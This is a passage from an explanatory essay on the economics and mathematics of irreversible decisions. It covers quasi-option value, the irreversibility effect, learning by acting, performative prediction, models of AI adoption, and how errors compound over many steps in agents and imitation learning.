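The claim that quasi-option value can't be negative assumes that only the decision-maker acts on the information. A government that dislikes the study's result can ignore it, but other people may still act on it. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) considers systems in which failure is permanent and beliefs trigger action, as in a bank run, a default or a revolt. In these systems, more information can do harm, and it can be rational to choose to know less. For instance, a solvent bank might be better off without an audit if a mildly bad result would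 start a run that closes it. This doesn't contradict the theorem for a lone decision-maker, but many real irreversible decisions involve other people who react to the information.

### Does more learning always favour flexibility?

The irreversibility effect is the result that an agent who expects to learn more later should choose an option now that leaves more choices open. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices and for linear benefits, where each additional hectare is worth as much as the last. Most real choices are matters of degree, and their benefits level off. Hanemann warned in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some conclusions about option value need modification when the government can develop part of a valley, rather than all or none of it.

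The economist Larry Epstein found a general condition in 1980. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state it as follows. Let $x_1$ be the amount developed in the first period and $\pi$ the probabilities the government assigns to the possible states after it has received some signal. The best it can then expect from the second period is

$$J(x_1,\pi) = \max_{x_2 \in C(x_1)} \sum_i \pi_i\, B_2(x_1,x_2,z_i)$$

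where $B_2$ is the second-period benefit, $z_i$ is a state of the world, and $C(x_1)$ is the set of choices that the first decision has left. Let $x_1^*$ be the best first-period choice when the government expects a more informative signal, and $x_1^{**}$ the best choice when it expects a less informative one. Epstein's theorem says that, if $J$ is concave and differentiable in $x_1$,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_1} \text{ concave in } \pi \;\Rightarrow\; x_1^* \le x_1^{**}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_1} \text{ convex in } \pi \;\Rightarrow\; x_1^* \ge x_1^{**}$$

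One more unit of development today changes the value of tomorrow by an amount that depends on the government's beliefs. If the graph of this amount against beliefs bends downwards, a government that expects to learn more should develop less now, and if the graph bends upwards, that government should develop more.

A better signal spreads beliefs out. If a government starts with a belief of 50 percent, a perfect study will move it to either 0 or 100 percent, while a useless study will leave it at 50. The average belief is the same in both cases. But if the marginal value of developing, plotted against belief, is a curve that bends downwards, its average at 0 and 100 percent is lower than its value at 50. Better information therefore lowers the expected marginal value of developing, and the government develops less.

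The valley meets the condition. Suppose the government can develop any fraction of it, and let $\pi$ now be the probability that preservation is worth 22. If $\pi$ is below 10/22, the government will develop everything in the second period anyway, so developing a little more now makes no difference to that period. Above 10/22 it would rather keep what is left, and each unit already developed changes the second-period payoff by 10 − 22$\pi$, a loss. The slope is therefore

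$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_1} = \min(0,\; 10 - 22\pi)$$

which is flat at first and then falls, so it is concave. Without learning, $\pi$ stays at 1/2 and the slope is −1. Developing also gains 2 in the first period, so the total is +1, and the government should develop the whole valley. With a perfect study the slope is 0 half the time and −12 the other half, an average of −6. The total is now −4, and the government should develop none of it. These are the NPV of 1 and the margin of 4 by which waiting won above.

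#### Where the effect fails

In Epstein's own counterexample, someone spreads a sum of money over three periods, earning a known return on what they save in the first and an uncertain return on what they save in the second. Saving more at first is the flexible choice, because nobody can later invest what they have already spent. Should people save more in the first period if they will learn the uncertain return before the second decision?

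Whether people save more when they expect to learn about future returns depends on how willing they are to shift consumption between periods, which economists call the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. In one example, a person starts with 100. First-period savings keep their value, and second-period savings either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal odds. A person who learns finds out which will happen before choosing how much to save in the second period. With the utility function $\sqrt{c}$, which has an elasticity of 2, the best first-period saving is 71.9 without learning and 73.8 with it, as the irreversibility effect predicts. With $-1/c$, which has an elasticity of 1/2, learning lowers the best first-period saving from 71.1 to 70.3.

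The second person wants roughly equal consumption in every period. Learning the return will let them divide their money better later, so they expect to be better off in later periods and spend a little more now to balance this. Information benefits both people, but the second takes part of the gain early.

Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich turned such results into conditions on utility functions in 2000. For the family of functions in the saving example, the slope in Epstein's theorem is concave if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1 and convex if it is above 1. (The coefficient is the reciprocal of the elasticity, so $\sqrt{c}$ has 1/2 and $-1/c$ has 2.) For small risks, or an unknown with only two possible values, their condition is that absolute prudence must exceed twice absolute risk aversion:

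$$-\frac{u'''}{u''} > 2\left(-\frac{u''}{u'}\right)$$

The right-hand bracket measures how much an agent dislikes risk, and the left-hand side measures how strongly risk makes the agent want reserves.

Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont had offered a different condition in 1984, for cases where the first decision limits the second but does not otherwise affect second-period benefits. The effect holds if the total value of the first-period choice is strictly quasi-concave, meaning roughly that its graph has one peak and no flat stretches. They also gave a numerical example with more than one peak in which the effect fails, and concluded that the condition was necessary as well as sufficient.

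Narain and colleagues argue that the conditions given by Gollier, Jullien and Treich and by Freixas and Laffont are not necessary. Gollier, Jullien and Treich identify when the slope is concave or convex. By Epstein's theorem, this is sufficient for the choice to move in a given direction, but the choice can also move that way without it. In Freixas and Laffont's numerical example, the single-peak condition and the irreversibility effect both fail, but one such example can't show that the effect requires the condition. When Narain and colleagues changed one benefit function in the example, the effect returned even though the total value still violated the condition.

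They seem right about the logic, but the dispute is partly about whether the guarantee must cover every possible study. A condition can be unnecessary for one valley and one study but still necessary for that guarantee. More broadly, *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) finds that only a restricted class of preferences appears to produce the precautionary effect for all signals. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) derive a necessary and sufficient condition and show that the effect of future information is generically ambiguous. All the classical models have a clear answer, which may be why the precautionary effect once looked more general than it is.

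#### What counts as flexible

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of flexibility. Epstein considered a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product. Once it knows the price, it can hire workers but can't buy or sell machines. Expecting to learn the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they can't. Epstein took this mixed result as a failure of the irreversibility effect.

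Narain and colleagues answer that the flexible number of machines also changes. What the firm wants to keep open is the range of output it can produce once it knows the price. If workers can easily replace machines, a small stock gives the widest range, because the firm can hire many workers when the price is high and few when it is low. If they can't, a large stock gives the widest range. They therefore write $\hat{x}_1$ for the most flexible choice, and say that the effect holds if

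$$|x_1^* - \hat{x}_1| \le |x_1^{**} - \hat{x}_1|$$

That is, expecting more information should bring the choice at least as close to $\hat{x}_1$. Under this definition, the firm shows the effect in both cases. The drawback is that we can no longer judge flexibility from the constraints alone, because we also have to know what the options are for. The measures of reversibility for AI systems had the same problem.

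The condition can also be stated without curvature. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds if the value of information rises with flexibility. This condition can fail because an extra option can make information worthless. If undeveloped land had a third use that paid 25 whatever happened, the government would choose it and ignore the study of the plant. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) accordingly uses a strict test, under which a change to a decision problem, such as an added option, makes information more valuable only if it does so for every possible signal and every prior belief.

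The saving example remains a real failure. Narain and colleagues also tested whether it is caused by risk aversion or by a preference for steady consumption over time. Ordinary expected utility ties the two together, so they ran simulations with preferences that separate them. First-period saving fell with learning only when the elasticity of substitution was below 1, regardless of the agent's risk aversion. They call this case special because analysts usually add up an investment's benefits over time. That reasoning is fair for a dam or a factory, but it is less convincing for decisions about a whole society's consumption, where economists often assume an elasticity below 1.

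The standard analysis also has one decision-maker with one aim. *The irreversibility effect and agency conflicts* adds a conflict of interest between two parties, one of which has information that the other lacks. In this model, the effect arises in more circumstances than it does without the conflict.

### When acting and waiting both commit

In the valley, only development is irreversible, but in climate policy, both emitting greenhouse gases and paying for plants that cut emissions are hard to undo. People have therefore used the same theory to argue for cutting emissions early and for cutting them late. The standard papers on the problem are Charles Kolstad's from 1996 and Alistair and David Ulph's from 1997.

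In a simple model of this trade-off, a government can build an abatement plant now or wait until it knows whether its emissions do serious harm. The probability of serious harm is $p$. The plant costs $C$, and the government could later sell it for $s$. If the government waits and the emissions prove harmful, it builds the plant then, but the gas already emitted does lasting damage $D$.

If the government builds now, it pays $C$, and gets $s$ back when the emissions prove harmless. The expected cost is $C - (1-p)s$. If it waits, it pays $C + D$ when they prove harmful and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is $p(C + D)$. Building now is therefore better if

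$$(1-p)(C - s) < pD$$

The left side is the unrecoverable part of the investment times the chance that it was unnecessary. The right side is the lasting damage times the chance that it happens.

Suppose the odds are even, the plant costs 6 and waiting does damage of 4. If the plant has no resale value, building now costs 6 and waiting costs 5 on average, so the government should wait. If it could sell the plant for 3, building now would cost 4.5 on average, so it should build now. The two cases differ only in how much of the investment the government can recover.

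The OECD chapter notes that a decision tree for the common proposal to postpone climate policy until the science improves has to include the damage that builds up in the meantime. It also raises the problem that nobody knows the probability or size of some catastrophic outcomes. Waiting may still help if better probability estimates will become available, but the formula above requires a value of $p$ today. The formula also treats $D$ as fixed, whereas damage may jump once emissions pass some tipping point.

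### How people behave

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested Henry's version of the effect in the laboratory. Students made a choice that restricted a later one. Those who expected more information before the later choice took a less irreversible position at the start, which Rauchs and Willinger describe as strong support for the theory. They also ran an experiment on attitudes to risk and talked informally with the students afterwards.

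The students' choices could agree with the theory without the students computing expected utilities. In a companion article, *Experiments on Sequential Decision-Making* (1996), Willinger and Rauchs dropped specific assumptions about how people decide. They found the effect again and concluded that it is compatible with behaviour that doesn't maximise expected utility. Perhaps the students needed only a rule of thumb such as "don't commit yourself if you're about to find out more", which gives the right answer in situations like the valley.

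Later experiments have mostly asked something different: do people wait long enough? In *Learning to wait* (2009), subjects watched the value of an investment drift up and down at random and decided when to pay a fixed cost to seize it. The best policy is to invest when the value first reaches

$$V^* = (1 + w^*)\,C$$

where $C$ is the cost and $w^*$ is a premium for giving up the option to wait. With a premium of 0.5, for example, an investor who must pay 10 should hold out for a value of 15. The premium depends on how the value tends to move, how much it fluctuates, and how likely the opportunity is to disappear.

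When the optimal premium was low, subjects invested at close to the optimal value on average. When it was medium or high, they invested too early. They still waited for higher values where they should in theory, and by the last block of 20 periods they had moved closer to the optimum. They seem to have learned from practice what they had not worked out in advance, an opportunity that someone facing a single irreversible decision does not have.

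In *Does timing matter?*, Ihli, Maart-Noelck and Musshoff had farmers decide when to invest in an agricultural technology and when to give one up. The real options approach, which counts the value of waiting, matched their decisions more closely than classical investment theory, which doesn't, though neither matched exactly. The farmers also learned from repeated decisions.

These investment experiments show that people sense the value of waiting but often underestimate it. They are weaker evidence about the irreversibility effect, because testing it requires comparing the same decision with more and with less information to come.

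Surveys suggest that the value of waiting can be large. The OECD chapter describes a study in which Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people what they would pay for cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Paying at once would have meant giving up the chance to spend a year learning what the improvement was worth to them. The compensation they implicitly wanted for losing that chance was more than 75 percent of their average total willingness to pay. The percentage itself is not very reliable, because the sample was small and the payment was hypothetical.

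A study of actual land use found a smaller role for waiting. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues (2002) estimated quasi-option value for tropical forests in Costa Rica and found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest. But uncertainty mattered much less than how one values the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast one expects the remaining forest to gain value as it becomes scarcer.

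## When only acting produces the information

The government that kept the valley wild would have learned what the valley's plant was worth between the two periods, whatever it did in the first. Often, though, getting the information requires acting. A company finds out whether there is oil under a forest by drilling, and a shop finds out what customers will pay by charging them. If they wait, they keep all their options but learn nothing that would help them choose.

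Suppose that only clearing land reveals what the plant is worth, and that clearing a given share of the valley gives an equal chance of finding out. Let $c$ be the share the government keeps wild, so that the chance of news is $1-c$. Without news, keeping the whole valley was worth 1 less than developing it at once. The quasi-option value was 5, but now the government gets it only if the news comes. The plan is therefore worth

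$$20 - c + 5c(1-c)$$

Clearing the whole valley gives 20 and keeping it all wild gives 19. The best plan is to keep 40 percent, which gives 20.8. The government should therefore irreversibly clear more than half the valley, partly to find out what to do with the rest. It should stop partway because of the product $c(1-c)$. More clearing makes news more likely but leaves less wild land, which is the only land the news is useful for.

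### Testing value and waiting value

Real cases usually mix both kinds of learning. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, let the probability of news before the second decision be

$$\pi = q + \lambda(1-c)$$

where $q$ is the chance that news arrives by itself and $\lambda$ measures how much development adds to it. They then compare the best plans under three conditions: no news can come in time ($V_{none}$), only time can bring it ($V_{time}$), or both time and development can ($V_{both}$). Waiting value and testing value are the two differences:

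$$WV = V_{time} - V_{none}, \qquad TV = V_{both} - V_{time}$$

Imagine a forest that is equally likely to turn out valuable or not. Compared with clearing it, keeping it through the second period gains 100 if it is valuable and loses 150 if it isn't. Without news, the government would therefore clear whatever is left. Keeping the forest through the first period also has a cost, $k$. Relative to clearing everything at once, keeping a share $c$ is worth

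$$c\,(50\pi - k)$$

If news can only come by itself, $\pi$ is fixed and the government should keep either everything or nothing. If clearing also produces news, the bracket shrinks as $c$ grows, and the best choice can lie in between. With $q = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 1/3$, the results are:

| Cost of keeping the forest at first | Best share to keep if only time brings news | Best share to keep if clearing can too | Waiting value | Testing value |
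|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 35% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 100% | 65% | 5 | 2.0 |

In the second row, the chance to learn by clearing leads the government to clear more, as one would expect. In the first row, it leads the government to clear less. The government would otherwise have cleared the whole forest, because waiting for news meant giving up too much. Instead it clears 65 percent, which raises the chance of news enough to make keeping the rest worthwhile.

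Attanasi and Montesano also state that testing value always rises with the chance of free news. Their formulas support this when the cost is 30, but when it is 20, raising $q$ from 50 to 60 percent cuts testing value from 2.0 to 0.7, because waiting already gives the government most of the information it needs.

The best size for a test depends on how quickly information increases with the amount of development. In 1984 A. M. Freeman assumed that any amount of development reveals everything, so a tiny clearing would be enough. Attanasi and Montesano think that felling a few trees usually reveals little about whether a species will die out, and that felling more trees reveals more. The argument also applies only to projects that can be usefully tested in part, such as clearing a forest, since a government can't learn much from building a third of a dam.

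### Giving up on the better option

Even when every step is reversible, an agent that learns only from its own actions can make a permanent mistake. For example, a risky option might pay +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, while a safe one always pays 0. The risky option pays 0.2 more per try on average. If learners who don't know these odds drop the risky option for good after their first loss, 40 percent of them drop it on the first try and never find out that it was better. By the fifth try, 92 percent have dropped it.

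This rule is hasty, but a perfectly rational learner can make the same mistake. Economists study the problem with bandit models, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the idea to a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. He showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy may still never learn which price is best, a result called incomplete learning. An experiment costs money now and pays off later, and the seller discounts later profits. Once the seller is pessimistic enough about a price, trying it again isn't worth the cost. The seller then gets no new evidence about that price and so remains pessimistic about it.

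Suppose a learner knows that the risky option wins either 60 or 40 percent of the time and at first considers the two rates equally likely. The best policy is to keep trying the option until losses exceed wins by some number $m$, which depends on the discount factor. If the option's true rate is 60 percent, the chance that the learner abandons it at some point is $(2/3)^m$.

| Discount factor | Losses minus wins at which to quit | Chance of abandoning the better option |
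|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1% |

When a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 quits, it still gives the option a 31 percent chance of being the good one. Quitting is still right, because the expected losses from finding out outweigh the value of knowing. The learner can return to the option, whereas a cleared forest is gone, but only another try could give it a reason to return. A more patient learner is less likely to give up on a good option, and the extra trials do only modest harm here because each loss is only 1. Patience doesn't help where a single bad trial can be fatal.

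Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the general pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Someone who overrates a restaurant goes back and corrects the error, but someone who underrates it stays away, so the error remains. Learning is therefore biased against risky and novel options, and people can look timid or conservative without disliking risk or change. Denrell and March find that the bias shrinks when learners adapt more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory. However, such learners also stick with bad options for longer. In the example above, a learner who waits for a deficit of 6 instead of 2 loses 6 instead of 2 whenever the option is bad.

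A learner can underestimate an option even without avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two payoffs were positive on average, but only once more if they weren't. The learner's overall average is then −0.14 in expectation, and 59 percent of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because an initial average of +1 shrinks to about 1/6 after ten more tries, whereas an initial average of −1 shrinks only to about −2/3 after one.

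Careful statistics can only partly remove the bias. Denrell proves that learners who update by Bayes' rule are right on average, however they choose their sample sizes. But when a good start leads to a larger sample, and payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most of these learners end up with estimates below the true average of the options they face, while a minority end up with estimates well above it. Someone who polls such learners and goes with the majority will therefore underrate the option, even though every learner updated correctly.

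Experimental evidence for the hot stove effect is mixed. Denrell cites good support for it in individuals, as well as field data on risk-taking by executives. But Biele, Erev and Ert's *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* reports two experiments with options whose payoffs change over time, in which the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. This contradicts the effect as a general law of behaviour, but perhaps not the mechanism behind it, because people who know that payoffs change have a reason to try an option again after a bad outcome.

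### When a rule changes the population it is estimated on

In the bandit, the agent's choices determine which facts it sees but don't change the odds. In other problems, actions can also change the facts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it considers them likely to default. The high rate makes default even more likely, so the bank's later data will seem to confirm its forecast, although the forecast partly caused the result.

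Let $\theta$ stand for the bank's rule and $D(\theta)$ for the population that results from using it. With $\ell(Z;\theta)$ as the error the rule makes on a case $Z$, Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good rule:

$$\theta_{stable} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{stable})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{opt} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

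A stable rule is the best rule for the population it produces, so re-estimating it on new data changes nothing. An optimal rule has the lowest error when each rule is measured on the population it produces.

Their example is a biased coin, which can be recast as a bank with two equally large groups of customers. The bank forecasts that a share $0.5+\theta$ of the first group and $0.5-\theta$ of the second will repay. The first group therefore gets cheaper loans, which makes the true shares $0.7+0.25\theta$ and $0.3-0.25\theta$. A bank that starts by treating everyone alike sees 70 and 30 percent repay, adopts those figures as its forecasts, and then sees 75 and 25 percent. If it keeps updating, it settles at about 77 and 23 percent, where forecasts and results agree exactly.

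That is the stable rule, but it isn't the optimal one. The bank would do better to forecast 90 and 10 percent. The true figures would then be 80 and 20, so both forecasts would be wrong, but the average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170 because the customers would have become easier to predict. The bank can't discover this by checking its forecasts against its data, since under the stable rule they match perfectly. It would have to try a different rule or work out in advance how customers would respond. "Optimal" here refers only to forecast error, which the bank would reduce by driving more of the second group into default.

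Re-estimation doesn't always settle down. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it is lower, so the forecaster swings between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that re-estimation converges to a single stable rule if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the population shifts when the rule changes by one unit, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the error function, and $\beta$ bounds how fast its slope can change. Every stable rule also lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L$ bounds how strongly the error responds to a change in the data, so a stable rule is nearly optimal if people respond only weakly to the rule. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) warns that this result helps little when nobody can bound the response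 beforehand.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a choice similar to the one between testing and waiting. With each new observation, a learner can put its current rule into use, which shifts the population, or keep collecting data from the population as it is. The learner may fail to reach a stable rule if it never uses a new one, even though this avoids the shift, or if it changes its rule so readily that the population shifts too much.

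The basic framework is seriously limited for irreversible actions because it assumes that a rule produces the same population whenever the bank uses it. Under this assumption, a bank that withdraws a ruinous interest rate gets its old customers back as they were. But if some of them have gone bankrupt, the population depends on every rule the bank has used, and returning to the old rule doesn't restore the old data.

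### Adopting a technology that may do lasting harm

Whether learning requires action also divides two economic models of how fast to adopt a new technology, both written with AI in mind. In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability $\mu$, the new technology will sooner or later cause a disaster, which arrives at a rate $h$ per year. Sectors using the technology then suffer damage, and each of them has a probability $\eta$ of being unable to switch back. When the two technologies suit a sector equally well, it should adopt the new one if

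$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu h \eta \left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta - 1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

Here $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, $g_N$ and $g_O$ their growth rates, $\rho$ the discount rate, and $\delta$ the damage as a multiple of the sector's output. The left side is the gain from using the new technology now, and the right side is the chance of getting stuck times the value of everything the sector would then lose.

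As long as no disaster happens, society becomes more confident that none will, and more sectors adopt the new technology. Whether an uneventful past justifies that much confidence is a separate question. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. By then the probability of a disaster has fallen to about 3 percent. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption is slower for the better technology because, in this model, the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

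Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology, and would find out about the disaster even if none had. They defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. His model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit $b$ per unit and, with probability $\mu$, a larger damage $d$. If the technology is harmful, the chance of a warning before the second period equals the share $x$ adopted in the first. When adoption is irreversible and the planner would adopt fully without a warning, the expected value is

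$$(x+\delta)(b - \mu d) + \delta\mu(d-b)\,x(1-x)$$

where $\delta$ is now the discount factor. The first term is what adoption is worth without learning. The second is the value of a possible warning, and it has the same form as in the valley: the chance of learning times the share not yet committed. The best first step is

$$x = \frac12 + \frac{b-\mu d}{2\delta\mu(d-b)}$$

or full adoption if this exceeds 1. (Gans's draft prints the formula with a slip, but this version follows from its own objective.) For a pessimistic planner the result must also beat adopting nothing. With $b = 1$, $d = 2$, a discount factor of 0.9 and a lab that has a 50 percent chance of detecting any harm, the model recommends adopting these shares in the first period:

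| How the planner learns | Can adoption be reversed? | Harm 45% likely | Harm 52% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No | 100% | 0% |
| By adopting | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By adopting | No | 62% | 46% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

The first planner is slightly optimistic and the second slightly pessimistic. If adoption is irreversible, learning in the lab makes the optimist wait, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Learning by adopting makes the optimist more cautious and the pessimist bolder than they would be with no learning. If adoption is reversible, learning by adopting makes even the pessimist adopt fully, because the planner can withdraw a harmful technology after one period.

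The two models differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, irreversibility is a reason to hold back when society can learn without adopting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society might learn something from early adoption, and they suggest experiments in a few sectors as a topic for future work. Gans recommends full adoption in the irreversible case only if the planner is already fairly confident.

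The right assumption probably differs from harm to harm. Gans notes that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in actual use. Such tests are less informative when the harm depends on how millions of people change their behaviour. A trial can show that pupils use a chatbot to do their homework, but not what schools will look like once they have all adjusted to it.

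The optimal first step in Gans's model may be too large even for harms that appear only in use, because the model assumes that the chance of a warning is proportional to adoption. If adopting 5 percent gave a 90 percent chance of exposing any harm, and adopting more didn't raise that chance, both planners in the table should stop at 5 percent when adoption is irreversible. The case for early adoption would be weaker still if a harm took more than one period to appear, because the planner would already be committed and would still have no warning by the next decision.

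## How errors and small risks compound over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100 has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, because 0.99 to the 100th power is about 0.366. If a mistake can't be undone, a risk that looks negligible at each step can determine the outcome of the whole sequence.

### The arithmetic of survival

The hazard $h_t$ is the probability that an unrecoverable loss happens in step $t$, given that it has not happened before. The chance of surviving $n$ steps is

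$$S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

With a constant hazard $h$ per step, the probability of surviving $n$ steps is $(1-h)^n$. This shrinks towards zero however small $h$ is, so the agent is certain to suffer the loss eventually. A hazard of 1 percent gives even odds of survival after 69 steps, and a hazard of 0.1 percent after 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) stress that small improvements in accuracy also compound. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent is a small gain on a single step, but it makes the agent as reliable over tasks ten times as long.

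Repetition can also change which risks are worth taking. On a single voyage past the Sirens, a sailor with a 0.5 percent chance of death did better with open ears than with wax. If he makes 100 voyages with open ears, he has only a 61 percent chance of surviving them all. Like the owner of the breakable machine who retires after a known number of steps, he should take the risk only near the end, which means on the last ten voyages if he doesn't discount the future.

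An agent that acts forever has a positive chance of surviving if and only if its hazards have a finite sum and none of them equals 1. Since $1-h$ is never more than $e^{-h}$, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is at most $e^{-(h_1+\dots+h_n)}$, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. Conversely, the chance of a loss after a given step can't exceed the sum of the remaining hazards. If the total is finite, that remaining sum eventually drops below 1, which leaves some chance of never suffering the loss.

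Take the hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Each factor is $1 - 1/k^2 = \frac{(k-1)(k+1)}{k^2}$, and most of the terms cancel when we multiply:

$$\prod_{k=2}^{n}\Big(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\Big) = \frac{n+1}{2n} \;\to\; \frac12$$

An agent that faces hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on at successive steps survives forever with probability one half. If the hazards are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving through the step with hazard $1/n$ is only $1/n$, so eventual loss is certain even though the hazard falls to zero. By the hundredth step, the hazard is about 1 in 10,000 in the first case and 1 in 100 in the second.

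### Independence and repair

The product formula holds if each hazard is conditional on having survived so far, even when hazards rise as past actions accumulate, as they may near a tipping point. But people usually know only an average error rate, and raising its complement to the power $n$ assumes that steps fail independently and at the same rate. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2 percent risk per step. The average risk on the first step is 1 percent, which would give a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 steps if it applied to every task, but the actual chance is 57 percent. The measured hazard also falls over time because the risky tasks tend to fail early and leave the safe ones, although no single task gets safer.

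The arithmetic also holds only if nobody repairs mistakes. If the agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps but catches nine in ten before they do lasting harm, the chance of lasting harm at each step falls to 0.1 percent, and the chance of surviving 100 steps rises to about 90 percent. Loss is still certain in the long run, because the risk at each step stays constant.

To keep the sum of its hazards (the chances of error at each step) finite, an agent has to check more carefully as the task gets longer. It could collect independent answers to each step until one answer leads by three votes. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps, even if all the wrong answers agree. Requiring a lead one vote larger makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer. At the millionth step, a lead of seven votes keeps the hazard below one over the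 square of the step number. An agent can stay below that bound at every step by slowly raising the required lead, which keeps the sum finite.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies voting to language models. The system collected at least three answers for each move and solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error. Because the vote comes before the move, this method can prevent mistakes even in moves that can't be undone. It can't help when the answers share the same mistake, and a few steps needed notably more rounds of voting than the rest.

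### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Some mistakes leave the agent in a state where it doesn't know what to do, so it makes more mistakes. Researchers have studied this most closely in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert's recorded decisions. A program that learns to drive from someone who always stays in the middle of the lane has no example to follow once it drifts to the edge.

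Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's average error rate in the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert, so the chance of any mistake within $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. After the first mistake the learner may be anywhere, and in the worst case it goes wrong on every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

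$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T\varepsilon \times T = J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.1 percent and no recovery, the learner spoils an average of 4.9 steps out of 100 but 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. If mistakes stayed isolated, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Some problems do produce this quadratic growth, so it isn't just the result of a cautious proof.

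The remedy of Ross and colleagues is an interactive procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's recorded decisions.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the learner on all of it, and repeat.

The learner thus gets lessons about the edge of the lane because it has been there. After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

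$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon + \text{a constant}$$

where $\varepsilon$ now measures errors in the states that the learners themselves reach, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can steer back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. But if the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can't help. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The procedure also has to let the learner make mistakes in order to collect its data. That is harmless in the video games on which Ross and colleagues tested it, but not on a cliff road, unless a mentor can step in first.

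Later work shows that the penalty for length depends heavily on the setting. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), found that changing the loss, the score the learner minimises in training, can remove the penalty, even without interaction. This result concerns discrete actions, such as choosing the next word or chess move, which a program can copy exactly. A copied continuous action, such as a steering angle, will always be slightly off, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that the result doesn't carry over to robots with such actions, because the learner would have to match the expert more closely than is feasible.

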